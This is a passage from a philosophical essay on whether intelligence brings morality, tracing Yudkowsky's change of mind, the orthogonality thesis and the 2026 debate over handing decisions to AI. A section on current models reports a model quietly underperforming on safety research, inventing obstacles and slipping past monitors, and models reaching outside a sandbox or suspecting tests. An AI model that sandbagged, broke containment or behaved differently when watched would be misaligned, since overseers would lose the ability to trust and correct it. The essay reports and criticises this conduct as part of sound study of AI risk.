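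His other argument is better, because it shows how to build a mind that a given moral argument wouldn't convince. Suppose a mind has just accepted the argument, and a transistor in it registers this by putting out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with one extra part that sets the output to −3 volts at that moment. Yudkowsky pictures the part as a little grey man under a trapdoor. For the argument to convince the second mind too, something that nobody built would have to appear from nowhere and stop him. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds".

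He thinks people resist this because they imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the program, finds parts of it unreasonable and overrules them. But an AI has nothing apart from its program to do the overruling. Programmers can add a routine that reviews the rest of the code, but it will apply whatever standards they built into it.

The grey man can block any argument, including a proof in arithmetic. Yudkowsky gives an example from probability. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule for predicting the next ball, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one to the count of each color:

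P(next ball is red) = (4 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 5/7

Another mind could follow the same laws of probability from a different starting assumption about the barrel and arrive at 2/7. Yudkowsky concluded that objectivity can't consist in persuading every possible mind, in science or in ethics, though he did not conclude that science is arbitrary. His argument is therefore against the claim that knowing what is right would be enough to motivate a superintelligence to do it. It does not rule out moral realism or the claim that a superintelligence would know what is right.

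A defender of the early belief can reply that it was only ever about minds that reason well, not madmen or pocket calculators. Whether this reply works depends on what a mind loses by rejecting a good argument. If four fifths of the balls really are red, the mind that says 2/7 will bet on white and lose four times out of five. A mind that bets like this about everything won't be able to build a working bridge, let alone take over the world. But a mind with a grey man under its moral conclusions can predict the balls as well as any other mind, and can build working bridges. Unless rejecting moral truths damages a mind's other abilities, such a mind could still be very capable.

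One of the essay's first commenters, who claimed to be "a moral realist at heart", suggested teaching an AI what people think is right and wrong and then letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run while it made that judgment, and where the code would have come from. The commenter answered that if anyone knew, the AI would not be smarter than a human, and that other code, influenced by data from the world, might have written it in a way no programmer could follow. Companies now build AI in roughly this way, since training produces the model's internal rules and no engineer writes them down. But developers still choose what the training rewards, so Yudkowsky's question about where the standard comes from still applies.

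### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in 1998 that recognizing what is good and being moved to do it are different things. Fourteen years later, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the distinction into the orthogonality thesis. His argument is short:

1. Intelligence is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.
2. An agent can put that skill to work for any end.
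3. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

He allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Given the definition of intelligence, the second step is hard to deny. The obvious objection is that a very intelligent machine would acquire moral beliefs, and that those beliefs alone would motivate it. Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire would answer this, but Bostrom did not want to depend on it. He pointed out that a machine might have other desires that outweigh its moral beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. He even considered the case most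 favorable to the young Yudkowsky, in which objective moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them. He argued that a machine could still be a superb planner but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defended a narrower thesis in more detail. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"). He also set aside goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what they were. In the online draft, he identified his target as the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He said the paper would succeed if it made people with that instinct produce arguments for it.

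Armstrong argues in three stages, beginning with agents that could exist in principle. Theorists have defined an ideal agent called AIXI that does about as well as any agent can at collecting whatever reward it is set to collect. Nobody could run it, because it needs unlimited computation, but one can imagine it designing a smaller agent for the real world with the same goal. Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies that an efficient agent with some goal G can exist must believe, among other things, that a human society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years, vast resources and a thorough knowledge of AI.

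The second stage concerns machines about as capable as people. Armstrong argues that developers who can build a human-level AI could give it any goal that some person has had, and people have wanted very different things. Developers could also give it goals that no person has had. A person with a gun to his head will put all his skill into a task that means nothing to him. Similarly, a program could combine an intelligent part with a simple part that measures progress towards a goal G and threatens the intelligent part when progress is poor. The program as a whole would then pursue G with its full intelligence.

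His most useful argument about superintelligence involves an Oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Suppose the Oracle is connected to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the Oracle what each available plan would lead to, then carries out the one that would yield the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. Anyone who thinks all superintelligences end up moral therefore has to hold that nobody could build an Oracle, or at least that nobody could use one for a bad purpose. But every superintelligence needs to be able to foresee the results of its actions, and it would be odd if that ability vanished whenever the goal changed.

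A believer in automatic morality could answer that an Oracle clever enough to be useful would understand what the paperclip machine was doing and refuse to help. That is possible, but it assumes that the Oracle would care, which is the point in dispute.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* criticizes the use of AIXI and argues that intelligence depends on embodiment. AIXI's performance depends on the abstract computer that interprets its instructions, and changing that computer can make it behave arbitrarily well or badly. If so, Armstrong can't treat AIXI as equally good at everything, and intelligence is not a quantity independent of the body and the task. But this gives no reason to expect an intelligent machine to be morally good, since a body suited to making paperclips will make the machine better at making them.

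### Possible and likely

Bostrom and Armstrong both limited their claims. Bostrom added in a note that his thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Armstrong thought he had made his restricted thesis more probable for the machines that people could build, but had not proved it. He wrote that in practice a particular team will build the first AIs with particular goals in mind, and that the thesis is useful to that team mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

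That is enough to refute the belief Yudkowsky held in the 1990s, and he was right to give it up. If capable machines with bad goals are possible, and especially if people could build them through carelessness, the builders have to choose the machines' goals.

The orthogonality thesis does not show that disaster is likely. Suppose there are a million ways to build a superintelligence. If one produces a machine that wants paperclips and the other 999,999 produce benevolent ones, the thesis holds for paperclips, and it would still hold if the numbers were reversed. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for moving from the claim that bad goals are possible to the claim that they are likely, and says the name encourages this because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky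 co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". That may be right, but supporting it requires evidence about how people train AI, which no argument about the space of possible minds can supply.

### Whether reason constrains values

The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that whether intelligence brings morality depends on whether rationality constrains values. On Hume's view it doesn't, so a perfectly rational machine could want anything. Kant thought that reason itself makes moral demands on anyone who has it. If Kant was right, a machine that became rational enough might become moral as a result.

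Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), which Armstrong mentions as the basis of one proposal about moral AI, contains one of the clearest attempts to show how this could work. In outline, Gewirth argues:

1. Any agent needs freedom and a degree of well-being to achieve its purposes, whatever they are.
2. It must therefore claim a right to them.
3. The only ground it has for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
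4. Other agents have the same ground, so it must grant them the same right or contradict itself.

If the argument works, it supports more of the early belief than most arguments do. A superintelligence would work out that it must respect other agents, consistency would move it to do so, and humans would benefit because they are agents. The difficulty is in the second step, the appeal to consistency. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs electricity and will protect its power supply, but it need not think that anybody *ought* to leave the power supply alone. It can treat a man reaching for the switch as a threat of the same kind as a thunderstorm. If it never claims a right for itself, it can ignore the rights of others without contradicting itself.

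Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, likewise argues that being an agent with a consistent policy for acting commits one to morality. Allan Gibbard replied that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible, seems perfectly conceivable. Derek Parfit argued instead that some aims are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Perhaps turning living people into paperclips is irrational in the same way.

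Bostrom answered that Parfit's man may be irrational but could still be extremely intelligent, since nothing in the example stops him from planning well. The same answer applies to Kant. If a rational being must be moral, the paperclip machine isn't rational, and people who were counting on it to be rational are no safer. The Kantian argument would still have to show that a being with great skill at planning also has reason in the fuller sense.

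*The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large share of the combinations of goal and intelligence that Bostrom allows can't exist, because any mind above a certain level of intelligence would discover those truths and be moved by them. Bostrom's suggestion that such a mind might lack the necessary faculty seems a little strained. A superintelligence is supposed to outdo people at nearly every intellectual task, so if people can grasp moral truths, it would be odd if a superintelligence couldn't. His other reply is stronger. A moral belief might motivate a mind to some degree without overriding its other motives, and it is hard to see how to show that the belief always overrides them without already assuming it.

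The philosophers Müller and Cannon object to the standard case for danger from AI, which combines the premise that AI may become so intelligent that people lose control of it with the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first premise requires *general* intelligence, of the broad human kind. The second is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching goals, because a being with general intelligence can ask whether its goals are worth having. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

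A superintelligence can ask whether its goals are right, but that ability does not settle what would make it change them. A man can reflect for years on whether he ought to love his children more than strangers and still love them more. People could also lose control to a machine that was merely much better than they are at planning, persuasion and engineering, which are all instrumental skills. The objection is a good reason to define terms, which Yudkowsky once refused to do, but it does not show that he was right to believe superintelligence would be automatically good.

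*the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the "practical version" of the thesis because, he says, anyone who accepts it can't regard education and knowledge "as instruments for moral betterment". Many people think that learning makes people better, and there is some historical support for this. But the people being educated already have sympathy, shame and a wish to be thought well of, and education may help them see what these feelings require. Even among people, knowledge doesn't reliably bring morality. Armstrong notes that scientists have included the humane Charles Darwin and also Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime program of biological experiments on prisoners. If Aaronson is right about people, knowledge might also morally improve an AI that already shared human concerns. Developers would first have to get the AI to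 share them, which Yudkowsky had assumed was unnecessary.

### Petersen's argument from learned goals

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Steve Petersen, 2016) is the fullest attempt to revive something like the early belief. Petersen argues as devil's advocate, almost entirely from premises that Bostrom accepts.

Petersen begins with the paperclip maximizer, whose simple-sounding goal leaves many cases undecided. Does a staple count as a paperclip? Does a clip 20 nanometers long, or one so flimsy that it would snap on first use? Does an ordinary clip count if the machine has turned all the paper, and all the people who used it, into clips? Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance but never all of them, and human values would be much harder to specify. A superintelligence with a complex goal will therefore have to *learn* what its goal is.

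This runs into a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason must have been its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet people seem to learn better goals. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to care about good company more than cash, saying that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it explains little, because "happiness" was too vague to guide him until he made it more specific.

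Petersen answers that a mind can fill in a vague goal by looking for coherence, the best overall fit among everything it believes and wants. Coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. Yudkowsky's 1998 Interim Goal System had no such guide. It was supposed to look for correct goals but had no way to recognize one.

The rest of the argument tries to get from coherence to ethics:

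1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future self. Someone with Parfit's indifference to Tuesdays would book a painful operation for a Tuesday, know that she would cancel it when the day came, and have to hire thugs to drag herself there. She is at war with herself.
2. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so for an AI there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. What connects them is a shared goal that runs from one to the next.
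3. The same connection runs backwards. The AI's designers are its predecessors, and to find out what its goal is, it should find out what they were trying to achieve. It will see that they wanted *useful* paperclips.
4. A designer might be mad or wicked, but her goals in turn came out of other people's. While the AI is still working out its own goal, it has no clear boundary at which to stop considering theirs.
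5. Reasoning towards the best fit among everybody's goals is more or less what ethical reasoning is. Petersen compares it to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

This is a serious argument, and unlike Kant's, it is about machines. If it succeeds, it supports the motivation claim, because the AI comes to care about other people's goals while settling its own. It also supports the claim that people would benefit, since the AI takes their goals into account.

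The third step is the weak one. A machine can know that its designers made it for a purpose without adopting that purpose. Children often know precisely what their parents hoped for and want something else, and there is nothing incoherent in that. Petersen's AI defers to its predecessors if it already treats their intentions as evidence about what it should want, and Yudkowsky had spent much of 2001 explaining how hard it would be to build that in. Blurry boundaries don't help much either, because a machine that can't say exactly where its own goals end and a stranger's begin may still give the stranger's almost no weight.

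Petersen concedes that someone might specify one alloy, one shape and a range of sizes so exactly that the goal needs no learning, and in that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He also points out that a series of plausible claims is much less plausible as a whole than any one of the claims. He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. Six independent steps, each 82 percent likely, would give the same figure (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30).

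Even at that estimate, Yudkowsky's plan of the 1990s would be worth the risk only if the gain from an ethical superintelligence were more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times the loss from an unethical one. If the loss is everyone now alive and everyone who might have lived later, it is hard to think of a gain that size. Petersen concluded that people should "tread very carefully", though he thought a 30 percent chance was high enough to affect how much money should go to AI safety instead of to people who are starving now.

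### What current models show

Petersen was right that developers would not write complicated goals out in code. Companies now train a model on an enormous amount of human writing and then train it further to behave as they want. People can now examine these models as well as thought experiments.

Current models support part of the knowledge claim. They can explain why an act is wrong, apply a principle to a case nobody has described before, and predict fairly well what people will condemn. They have learned what people think about morality, which is unsurprising given how much else they learned from people. In 1996, Yudkowsky was counting on superintelligence to discover moral truths that people had missed. These abilities don't show that a model could do that, and philosophers would have trouble agreeing that one had.

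Evidence on motivation comes from *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, in which OpenAI (2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it drop solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was presented as research on making AI more capable, and about 10 percent when presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

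The drop coincided with ethical doubts by the model. Some of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. So a newer model seems to have formed a moral judgment that changed what it did. This could encourage someone who hopes that conscience grows with intelligence, but the model acted on its doubts by quietly doing bad work on tasks meant to keep people safe, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Even if the doubts were sound, acting on them did not make the model honest or useful to the people relying on it. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning (training by reward) but could not identify the exact cause, so nobody can attribute the gap to intelligence alone.

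Anthropic's models make it still harder to credit intelligence for good behavior. In tests inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment that a model is supposed to stay in, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39 percent of scenarios. The figure was 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A twelvefold difference between highly capable models released by the same company within a short time suggests that behavior depends heavily on how the company trains them. The lower figures are less reassuring because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in the real world harder to predict.

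Comparisons like these can't show that intelligence brings morality, because developers change a model's abilities and its moral training at the same time. A fairer test would take two models of equal ability, train one to be helpful and the other to pursue some pointless or harmful goal, and make both steadily more capable. If the early belief were true, the two should behave more alike as they improved. If the orthogonality thesis is true, they could stay as different as they were at the start while each got better at pursuing its own goal. Even in this test, a tendency towards decency might come from the human writing both models learned from. Bostrom noted in 2012 that a machine made directly from a human template could inherit human motives. He was thinking of copied brains, but a model trained on billions of pages of human writing may inherit something of those motives too.

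Bad behavior is easier to interpret. If even one capable machine understands a rule, breaks it and hides the violation, then capability doesn't guarantee good conduct at that level. A defender of the early belief can still say that the guarantee begins at a higher level, and no test of a weaker machine can rule that out. Yudkowsky said something similar in 1998, when he thought truth would win out at *some* level of intelligence.

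### November 2026: whether to hand decisions to AI

The question returned in a different form in the autumn of 2026, when AI leaders argued in public about whether people should let superintelligent machines make important decisions for them. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. As Mills describes the reasoning, once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take charge becomes irrational or even unethical. People who hold this view point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should mostly stop driving if statistics show that the car is the safer driver.

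Mills connected the view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

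Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He thought AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", had mixed views about automating whole tasks, and said there might need to be limits on how freely AI builds the next AI. Axios stood by its report. Earlier that month, Altman had also used the phrase "terrible idea" about a gradual handover, and Castro suggests that the executives may differ less in practice than in what they say about each other.

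Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the expectation that AI will sideline humans goes well beyond one company. He called it a "silent consensus" in a lecture, and The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. On November 18 he published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), presenting it as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes hearing much the same from someone at a large AI lab, who did not want humanity to lose control but preferred that to everyone dying.

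Some people do favor a handover. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was entirely benevolent. Yudkowsky similarly told Bostrom in 1998 to leave the moral questions to the superintelligences, but he thought Alexander's condition unnecessary. Alexander expects a superintelligence to know better than people do what to aim at, but he doesn't expect it to care unless somebody has made it care and checked. Teslo asks how anybody could ever check, which is a reasonable question because the machine may recognize that it is being tested.

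Teslo also found a few people whose views were closer to the young Yudkowsky's bleaker ones. They would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced it, and the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis describes human beings as "an intermediary step". In 1999 Yudkowsky had written that humanity's role was to become or create its successors.

Amodei's reply raises an objection that none of the three claims in the early belief would answer. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Even if a machine knew what was right, wanted to do it, and would make everyone healthier and richer, people might still be entitled to run their own affairs, just as an adult may refuse excellent advice. A believer in handover can answer that a truly good machine would know this and leave people as much freedom as they ought to have. But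 the machine would still be deciding how much that was, and most people would have had no say in whether to install it.

Williams (2026) disputes Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial matches what Amodei has said all along, but doubts that it settles much. He argues that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or would quickly fall apart.

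## What the change of mind shows about how worry over misaligned AI began

People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about Yudkowsky too, and both sides use his change of mind as evidence. It could help answer where worry about misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want) came from, why a community formed around that worry, and whether the worry is justified. His biography can explain a good deal about the community without settling whether the worry is justified.

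### A witness against his own hopes

On the most favorable reading, Yudkowsky is a reluctant witness. He wanted superintelligence to be automatically good, had defended the idea in public for years, and had helped found an institute based on it. Then he found the flaw in the idea and gave up his plan. Courts and historians give extra weight to testimony that goes against the witness's own interests, and on this reading his warning deserves the same.

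In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for his 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky writes that he "spent several years as an accelerationist", hoping to create AI as quickly as possible. He adds that he and Soares still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures". Readers therefore can't dismiss him as someone who dislikes technology.

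A single conversion is weak evidence, though. Suppose there were 20 enthusiasts like him in the 1990s, and each had a 20 percent chance of turning into a pessimist for bad reasons. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

so the public would almost certainly hear from such a convert even if the worry had no basis. Anyone who wants to learn from the change has to look at his reasons. Those are good reasons for rejecting the early belief, but they would be just as good if he had never held it.

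He also lost less by changing his mind than it seems. He gave up the chance to start coding, and with it some standing among people who were building AI. But he kept the institute, its funder and his own central role, and the new belief made his research seem more necessary. In 2002 he concluded only that a good superintelligence would have to be designed with great care. The conclusion that nobody is likely to manage this in time came much later, and his change of mind doesn't support it.

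### Garfinkel's list of predictions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same career. He wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* because he thought people were adopting the near certainty of "Death with Dignity" on trust. He gives six examples of what he considers dramatic overconfidence, and says openly that he cherry-picked them:

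1. **Nanotechnology.** Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected it to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to wipe out humanity by default.
2. **Building AI.** In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The documentation for Flare, the institute's programming language, promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically solve.
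3. **A sudden takeoff.** In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers who have a new insight, go down to a basement with little computing power, and create an AI that rewrites itself and soon transforms the world.
4. **The early case for AI risk.** Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks his arguments still had large gaps.
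5. **Coherence arguments.** These start from theorems showing that an agent whose preferences fit together acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Garfinkel agreed with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that the theorems imply little or nothing about how real AIs will behave.
6. **Silence about the record.** As far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

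The third example is the most relevant to his later views. Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that a human genome takes less than a gigabyte, and that a small difference in brain design separates people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel accepted that a fairly short program might produce a human-level mind. But running or training it might still take enormous computing power, and progress since 2008 has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

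Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to nearly all of this in the comments. He compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay, and noted that Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Yudkowsky had also warned that the 2001 forecast was "only a guess". He still held the views in the third, fourth and fifth examples, as did Habryka, so he had nothing to admit. Another commenter answered that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record.

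Habryka also found an acknowledgment that Garfinkel had missed. In a dialogue published in 2021, Yudkowsky made fun of his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who had predicted in 1999 that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He admitted that the prediction was wrong, but disliked people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. So the sixth example overstates Yudkowsky's silence about the mistake, though he had still not explained how it affected his confidence in his newer forecasts.

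Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Garfinkel was judging a pioneer by the wrong standard. He argued that most people have no embarrassing predictions because they never made any large claims, and that someone who opens up a new subject will inevitably have a mixed track record. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but proposed correcting for that and then giving his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel replied that a person can be unusually good at finding new ideas without being unusually good at estimating probabilities.

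Shah used pandemics to show how much the probability of AI doom can matter. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity does lasting good only if AI doesn't end humanity anyway. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 50 percent should therefore halve the value they assign to that work. At 99.99 percent, a figure Shah had heard only second-hand as Yudkowsky's, they should divide it by 10,000.

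After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he had not done enough to support his main claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky, and that he might drop the example about coherence arguments. He had chosen his examples after reading old documents, which gave him the impression that a dramatic belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he found he couldn't show that the examples were representative. He stood by the charge of overconfidence and rejected the comparison with a school essay, because few people of that age decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years working on the problem.

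Garfinkel's six examples do not include Yudkowsky's early belief that superintelligence would be automatically good, although it was probably his largest mistake, and none of them concerns whether intelligence brings morality. They are good reasons to doubt his predicted dates and his degree of confidence, but not to return to his 1997 belief. They also point to a gap in the 2008 essays. As Garfinkel observes, those essays examine why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI, but they explain much less about why he had expected nanotechnology and AI so soon.

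The complaint that he fails to learn from events extends to his later work. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, Collier notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand and thought its values would change drastically as it improved itself. The book is about neural networks, which companies train without designing their inner workings, and it gives this as a reason to expect alien values. Collier finds it suspicious that the conclusion stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely.

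The conclusion that AI is dangerous could still hold after the shift from hand-written to trained AI, because there may be a separate argument for danger from each kind. But if Yudkowsky would have predicted disaster from either kind, learning which one people built shouldn't have made him more confident. Collier also points out that today's models learn from human writing, which could give them values closer to human ones than Yudkowsky expected.

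### One machine, two endings

Other critics think his outlook barely changed. In their view, the same temperament led him to expect first that a machine would save everyone and later that it would kill everyone.

*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a hostile article in the New Statesman, divides Yudkowsky's thinking into three stages. At first he was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence. He then came to think it could be dangerous but might share human values if people designed it properly, and finally he rejected that possibility. Watkins thinks a fear of death lies behind all three stages, and sums up Yudkowsky's complaint about reality as "people die, therefore the world is not good". As evidence, Watkins quotes Yudkowsky's eulogy for his brother Yehuda, who died in 2004 at nineteen.

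Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) places Yudkowsky among the technologists and billionaires who expect technology to free humanity from its limits. Farrell (2025), reviewing the book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writes that Becker begins with Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, including perfect health and immortality. Becker later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Atlantic under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf calls that review scathing and thinks the book deserved it.

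Ben Goertzel, who was once head of research at Yudkowsky's institute, writes in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky has swung between claiming that "only I can build safe AGI" and claiming that anyone who builds it will kill everyone. Both descriptions are in Goertzel's words, and he had disagreed with Yudkowsky for years.

The fear-of-death explanation doesn't fit the dates very well. Yehuda's death can't have caused the change, because it happened about two years after Yudkowsky gave up the early belief. And in September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself and the entire human race, which would be odd if fear of death ruled him. Watkins is also careless about chronology, placing the founding of LessWrong before *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky had announced about a decade before the site began.

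Yudkowsky already feared that nanotechnology would destroy the world when he still believed superintelligence would save it. In the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, he regarded the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as a "virtual certainty", and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first partly for protection. By the end of 2002 he feared superintelligence as well.

As a description of what he believed, though, this reading is largely right. Before and after the change, he expected a small group to build an AI that would improve itself quickly and become too powerful for anyone to stop. He changed his mind about what the machine would *want*. A simplified calculation shows why it matters that he kept the rest:

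chance of disaster = (chance that one AI gains decisive power) × (chance that its aims are disastrous)

With invented figures of 0.9 and 0.05, the result is about 5 percent. Someone who gives up the early belief might raise the second figure to 0.9, which makes the result 81 percent. A person who fully agrees about the machine's aims but puts the first figure at 0.1 gets only 9 percent. Yudkowsky's change of mind concerned only the second figure, so it gives that person no reason to raise the first.

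His defenders say this overstates the importance of a sudden takeoff. Habryka thought it hardly mattered whether AI far surpassed human intelligence in one week or in four years, and Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on speed. Collier disagrees, because if AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems and learn from mistakes that don't kill everyone. Many AIs might also take power together more slowly, a danger the calculation leaves out.

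Even if one temperament explains both beliefs, one of them could still be true. A man drawn to extreme conclusions will often be wrong, but he may notice an extreme situation before calmer people do.

### Deep atheism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) connects the worry to a broader attitude that he calls "deep atheism". Unlike a shallow atheist, who only disbelieves in God, a deep atheist also refuses to trust the things that might take God's place, such as parents, traditions, nature, and finally intelligence. Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky as his main example and is sympathetic to much of the attitude.

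He reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. No good mind made the universe, so nothing guarantees that what exists is good.
2. An honest person can't assume that things are good because the alternative would be horrible.
3. For something to be good, it usually has to be arranged in a particular way. Someone who shakes a box of sand shouldn't expect to find a castle in it.
4. Without evidence, then, one should expect an arbitrary part of nature to be indifferent to what people care about.
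5. A mind is also part of nature. Intelligence helps it get what it wants, but doesn't supply it with good wants.

Humans are an exception to the fourth step because evolution gave them their values while shaping them to live among other humans. When they call things like love and friendship good, they judge by those values. An AI with a different history would have no such connection to those values.

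Carlsmith sees limits to this reasoning. The third step depends on what one values, since a box of shaken sand is already fine if only the absence of suffering matters. Expectations formed without evidence should also change quickly once evidence arrives. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but a man looking at his car doesn't need to worry about that. How far to trust a parent, a government or an AI is therefore mostly a question of fact, and constant vigilance has drawbacks too.

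This reading fits the essays better than the one based on fear of death. Yudkowsky's account begins with a quarrel over religion and nearly ends with *Beyond the Reach of God*. His early belief also had much in common with theism, since he expected a being that would know what was right and do it. As early as 1996, a member of the Extropians list had found that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the discussion into theology.

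But the reading doesn't explain why he changed his mind when he did. Yudkowsky lost his trust in religion and in his parents' judgment as a boy, and for years the loss made him trust intelligence *more*. Something else had to make him distrust intelligence too, and by his own account it was the insight about optimization. Deep atheism seems to describe the outlook he ended up with better than what led him there.

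In his next essay, Carlsmith suggests that people who trust nothing outside their control may want to control everything. In a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, the feared AI and its human opponents both want to direct the whole future, and differ mainly in what they would do with it. Carlsmith thinks this should make people cautious about seeking that much power, even for good ends. He also thinks one of the weaker parts of the argument is the claim that nearly all advanced AIs would seek power in dangerous ways, though he still finds the risk disturbingly high.

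### The worry before Yudkowsky

Several people had written about their worry over misaligned AI before Yudkowsky was born, so it probably did not come only from his temperament.

In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he didn't say what they would do with it.

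Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to the modern worry in a 1960 article in *Science*. He wrote that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he made the same point with W. W. Jacobs's story of a magic monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump also grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't intend, getting a man's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up.

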